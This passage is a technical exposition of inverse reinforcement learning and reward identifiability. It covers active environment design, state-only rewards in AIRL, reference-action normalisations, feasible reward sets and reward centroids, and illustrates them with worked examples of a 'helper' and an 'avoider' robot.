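An observer who can design the environments may be able to learn the reward from very few of them. Amin and Singh prove this for an agent that always acts optimally, whose reward depends only on the state and isn't constant. Their method has three stages:

- The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
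- The same procedure finds the worst state.
- In every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's position on a scale from worst to best.

The number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it is about 20.

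The helper and the avoider can be distinguished by offering a choice between an empty cell and an even gamble between the person and the hazard. Both agents rank the person at the top and the hazard at the bottom. The helper values the empty cell no more than the hazard, so it prefers the gamble, while the avoider values the empty cell as much as the person, so it prefers the empty cell. If both are softmax agents with a rationality constant of 1, the helper chooses the gamble 62% of the time and the avoider 38%, and the observer needs about 24 demonstrations to reach odds of 20 to 1.

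Because few observers can build any environment they like, Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. After each maze, the observer kept every reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour so far. A greedy algorithm then sampled ten new mazes and picked the one that would rule out the largest share of these functions in the worst case.

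After 25 mazes, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged 0.27 for the greedy algorithm and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy algorithm had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings the researchers tried. This is strong evidence that choosing experiments well saves effort, although the simulated agent never made a mistake and the observer saw its whole policy. Walls would not have helped an observer tell our helper from our avoider in a maze where every run had to end at the person or the hazard.

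### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

When no new data are available, an analyst can restrict the reward instead. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), whose reward bias we discussed earlier, is a well-known attempt. Its discriminator gives each transition from $s$ to $s'$ a score

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

and estimates the probability that the transition came from the expert as $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the learner's policy. The hope is that $g$ will learn the reward and $h$ will absorb any potential shaping, so that $g$ still works in a new environment.

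Kang examines what this achieves in the ideal case. When the learner has copied the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so its estimate is one half everywhere and $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The score therefore contains only the expert's choice probabilities, which the analyst could have counted directly. Splitting it into a reward and a potential takes four further conditions:

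- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The transitions are deterministic.
- The states are sufficiently connected, and the demonstrations cover them.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium.

If any of them fails, the ambiguity returns.

In the version of our example with waiting and returning, assuming that reward depends only on the state determines the reward up to a constant. With a discount factor of 0.9, the helper's policy implies a reward of 1.11 for each step spent with the person and 0 for each step in either of the other cells. This is the helper's own reward, received one step later.

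But a robot with a reward of 1 for stepping left, where the person happens to be, and 0 for everything else would have exactly the same policy, so the analyst would infer the same liking for people. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the fit, because in this small problem every softmax policy has a state-only reward that fits it perfectly. The state-only assumption therefore leads to the true reward only when the assumption holds, and the analyst needs some reason other than the fit to believe it.

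### Known rewards and normalisations

A reference action of known reward, which we earlier called an anchor, also gives a unique answer. Let $a_s$ be the reference action in state $s$. The proof that Kang presents first finds the values from

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

This system of equations has one equation and one unknown value for each state, and it has exactly one solution. The values and the policy then determine all the other rewards.

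In the one-step example, the probability of staying is 0.212. If the reward for staying is 0, the value of the middle cell is $-\log0.212=1.55$. The person's reward is then $\log0.576+1.55=1$ and the hazard's is 0, so the demonstrator is a helper. If the reward for staying is actually $-1$, every reward is 1 lower, and the demonstrator is the earlier agent that dislikes standing still. The method finds the true reward only if the analyst assumes the correct reward for the reference action.

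*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises the reference action to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. An analyst could measure this average, for example from a second data set that records rewards, but more often sets it to a convenient number such as 0. The paper calls the resulting reward a reward representative, meaning one of the rewards that fit.

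Another common choice is least squares, which picks the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares. The table shows the results of applying several of these rules to the original record, in which the demonstrator goes to the person 73.1% of the time and to the hazard otherwise.

| Rule | Person | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard's reward is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person's reward is 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rewards sum to 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
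| Least squares | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Least squares, weighted by frequency | 0.269 | −0.731 |

The last row weights each square by how often the demonstrator takes the action. Under this weighting, a helper that visits the person more often looks more like an avoider. Nothing in the record supports one row over another.

Least squares is more useful when the analyst has policies from two environments. Sampling errors then usually prevent any reward from fitting both policies exactly, so the analyst can choose the reward with the smallest total squared error. If the rank condition holds, this estimate approaches the true reward, up to a constant, as the data grow. Otherwise, many rewards tie for the smallest error, and the analyst must again choose a representative.

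Some questions have the same answer for every compatible reward, so any of those rewards can be used to answer them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that the logarithm of the policy, used as the reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. This reward also correctly predicts what the agent will do after losing some of its options. A hospital could therefore predict how its robot will behave when a corridor closes without knowing which compatible reward is right, though it would need to know this to predict what the robot will do when a new corridor opens.

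### Simple rewards and known features

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* deals with rewards that may change during a run. One of its algorithms looks for a compatible reward that changes as few times as possible. Another looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, by finding a low-rank table of rewards over time.

In simulations on a five-by-five grid, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The first algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes from 1 million trajectories and about one from 200,000. With too little data, the algorithm therefore underestimates how often the demonstrator's reward changes.

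The low-rank method generalised well to new grids. Given the exact policy from an open grid, it inferred a reward that was then used to predict the true agent's behaviour in a grid with barriers. The log-probability of that behaviour was $-1.252$ under the inferred reward, compared with $-1.250$ under the true reward and $-1.324$ under maximum entropy IRL with a fixed reward. The low-rank assumption was correct in this test because the true reward combined only two features.

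Neither preference can separate the helper from the avoider, because both agents have rewards that never change, which gives both no switches and a rank of 1. A preference for few nonzero rewards would not separate them either, since each agent has exactly one.

Knowing the reward's features can make the reward identifiable in an environment where it otherwise isn't. Shehab and colleagues give an efficient test for whether a softmax agent's demonstrations in one environment, with runs of fixed length, determine the reward up to a constant. An open five-by-five grid passed the test, but a grid with a strip that the agent could leave and never re-enter failed, because the rewards inside the strip could take many values. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. Under this assumption, demonstrations in a grid that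 had failed the test determined the reward up to a constant for all four placements of these landmarks, and exactly for three of them.

Distances would not separate the two weights in our row of three cells, because each step toward the person is also a step away from the hazard. The two distances always sum to 2, so adding the same number to both weights changes every reward equally. In an open room, a demonstrator could approach the person without changing its distance from the hazard, and its choices would then reveal the two weights separately. Those weights give the true reward only if distance is what the demonstrator cares about, and a good fit cannot establish that.

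### Keeping every compatible reward

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can keep the whole *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that fits the demonstrations. New demonstrations can then shrink the set, even if they come from people who make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) that the analyst knows an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly. The analyst discards every reward under which any demonstrator would lose more than that demonstrator's limit.

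They prove that the set can shrink to rewards whose best policy is truly optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This requires sufficiently varied demonstrators and nearly exact limits. They also construct cases in which a maximum entropy method with a separate rationality constant for each demonstrator keeps a sizeable error that their method avoids.

The method scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. The rewards for going to the person, staying put and going to the hazard become $(1,0,0)$ for the helper and $(0.5,0.5,0)$ for the avoider. A demonstrator who always goes to the person is optimal under both. Suppose a second demonstrator always stays, and the analyst is sure that it loses at most 0.2 relative to the best achievable reward. Staying would lose 1 under the helper's reward, so the analyst rules that reward out and keeps the avoider's. But if the second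 demonstrator is a lazy helper, the 0.2 limit is wrong and the analyst has ruled out the correct reward.

When several rewards remain, someone still has to decide what the robot should do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they treat the set $\mathcal R$. A cautious method chooses the policy $\pi'$ with the smallest worst-case loss,

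$$\min_{\pi'}\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_r-V^{\pi'}_r\Big),$$

where $V^\pi_r$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. An optimistic method picks any reward in the set and hopes that it is the right one, which is what most fitting programs do in effect. Other methods minimise the average loss over the set. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, because optimism often fails in new environments and caution can be excessive and hard to compute. Minimising the average loss is also simple, since it gives the same policy as planning with the average reward.

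### The danger of averaging

Averaging the helper's and avoider's rewards gives 0.5 for the person and $-0.5$ for the hazard. In simple cases, a robot that maximises this average goes to a person rather than an empty cell, and to an empty cell rather than a hazard. Neither choice loses any reward under either candidate.

Now suppose that a person has fallen on the far side of a wet floor, and the robot must cross it to reach them. Crossing is worth 1 under the helper candidate and $-1$ under the avoider. With even odds between the two, the average is 0, so a robot that uses only the average is indifferent between crossing and staying away. But either choice loses 0.5 on average compared with knowing which candidate is right, so the robot should ask somebody if asking would lose less than that. It can work this out only if it keeps both candidates rather than just their average.

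The average also depends on the units and on which compatible rewards are included. A helper with a reward of 2 and a rationality constant of 0.5 behaves exactly like ours in the demonstrations, but averaging its reward with the avoider's gives 1 for the person and $-0.5$ for the hazard, and the robot now crosses the floor. If we instead add a third compatible reward to the original pair, such as the earlier agent's $-1$ for the person and $-2$ for the hazard, the average for the person falls to 0.

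Lazzati and Metelli average over all compatible rewards whose values stay within fixed bounds, rather than choosing candidates by hand, and call the result the *reward centroid*. Their bounds give every policy equal weight in the original environment, apart from softmax policies with extremely rare actions. Other researchers had averaged over rewards between $-1$ and 1, which makes some policies more likely than others before the analyst has seen any data.

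For a softmax demonstrator, every compatible reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus terms that contain the values $v$. The bounds on $v$ are symmetric around 0, so these terms average to 0, and the centroid (the average of the compatible rewards) is $\lambda\log\pi$. For a demonstrator that always acts optimally, the centroid after rescaling is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the other actions in the states it visits. An analyst can estimate either centroid by counting actions, without knowing the transitions. In the original environment, the best policy under the centroid is also the best under the true reward.

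In a new environment, the centroid tends to make the robot repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on 10-by-10 grids, using a new environment where each action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies mostly repeated the old actions, much like a policy designed to copy how often the expert took each action in each state. They compared the policies by eye and did not score them against a true reward.

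In the hospital corridor, the centroid is the turn reward, which led to the robot entering the loading bay after the hospital rearranged the building. Averaging over every compatible reward is therefore no safer here than choosing one arbitrarily, because averaging removes the part of the reward that depends on where the actions lead.

Another option is to choose a reward for a particular use. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* describes another 2025 paper by Lazzati and Metelli, on choosing the best reward, that takes this approach. Its method may select a reward that doesn't fit the demonstrations at all. If the candidates are our helper and avoider, the helper's reward is a good choice for a robot that will only ever choose between people and empty cells, because approaching a person carries no penalty under either reward. No single reward removes the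 conflict in the case of the fallen person behind the wet floor.
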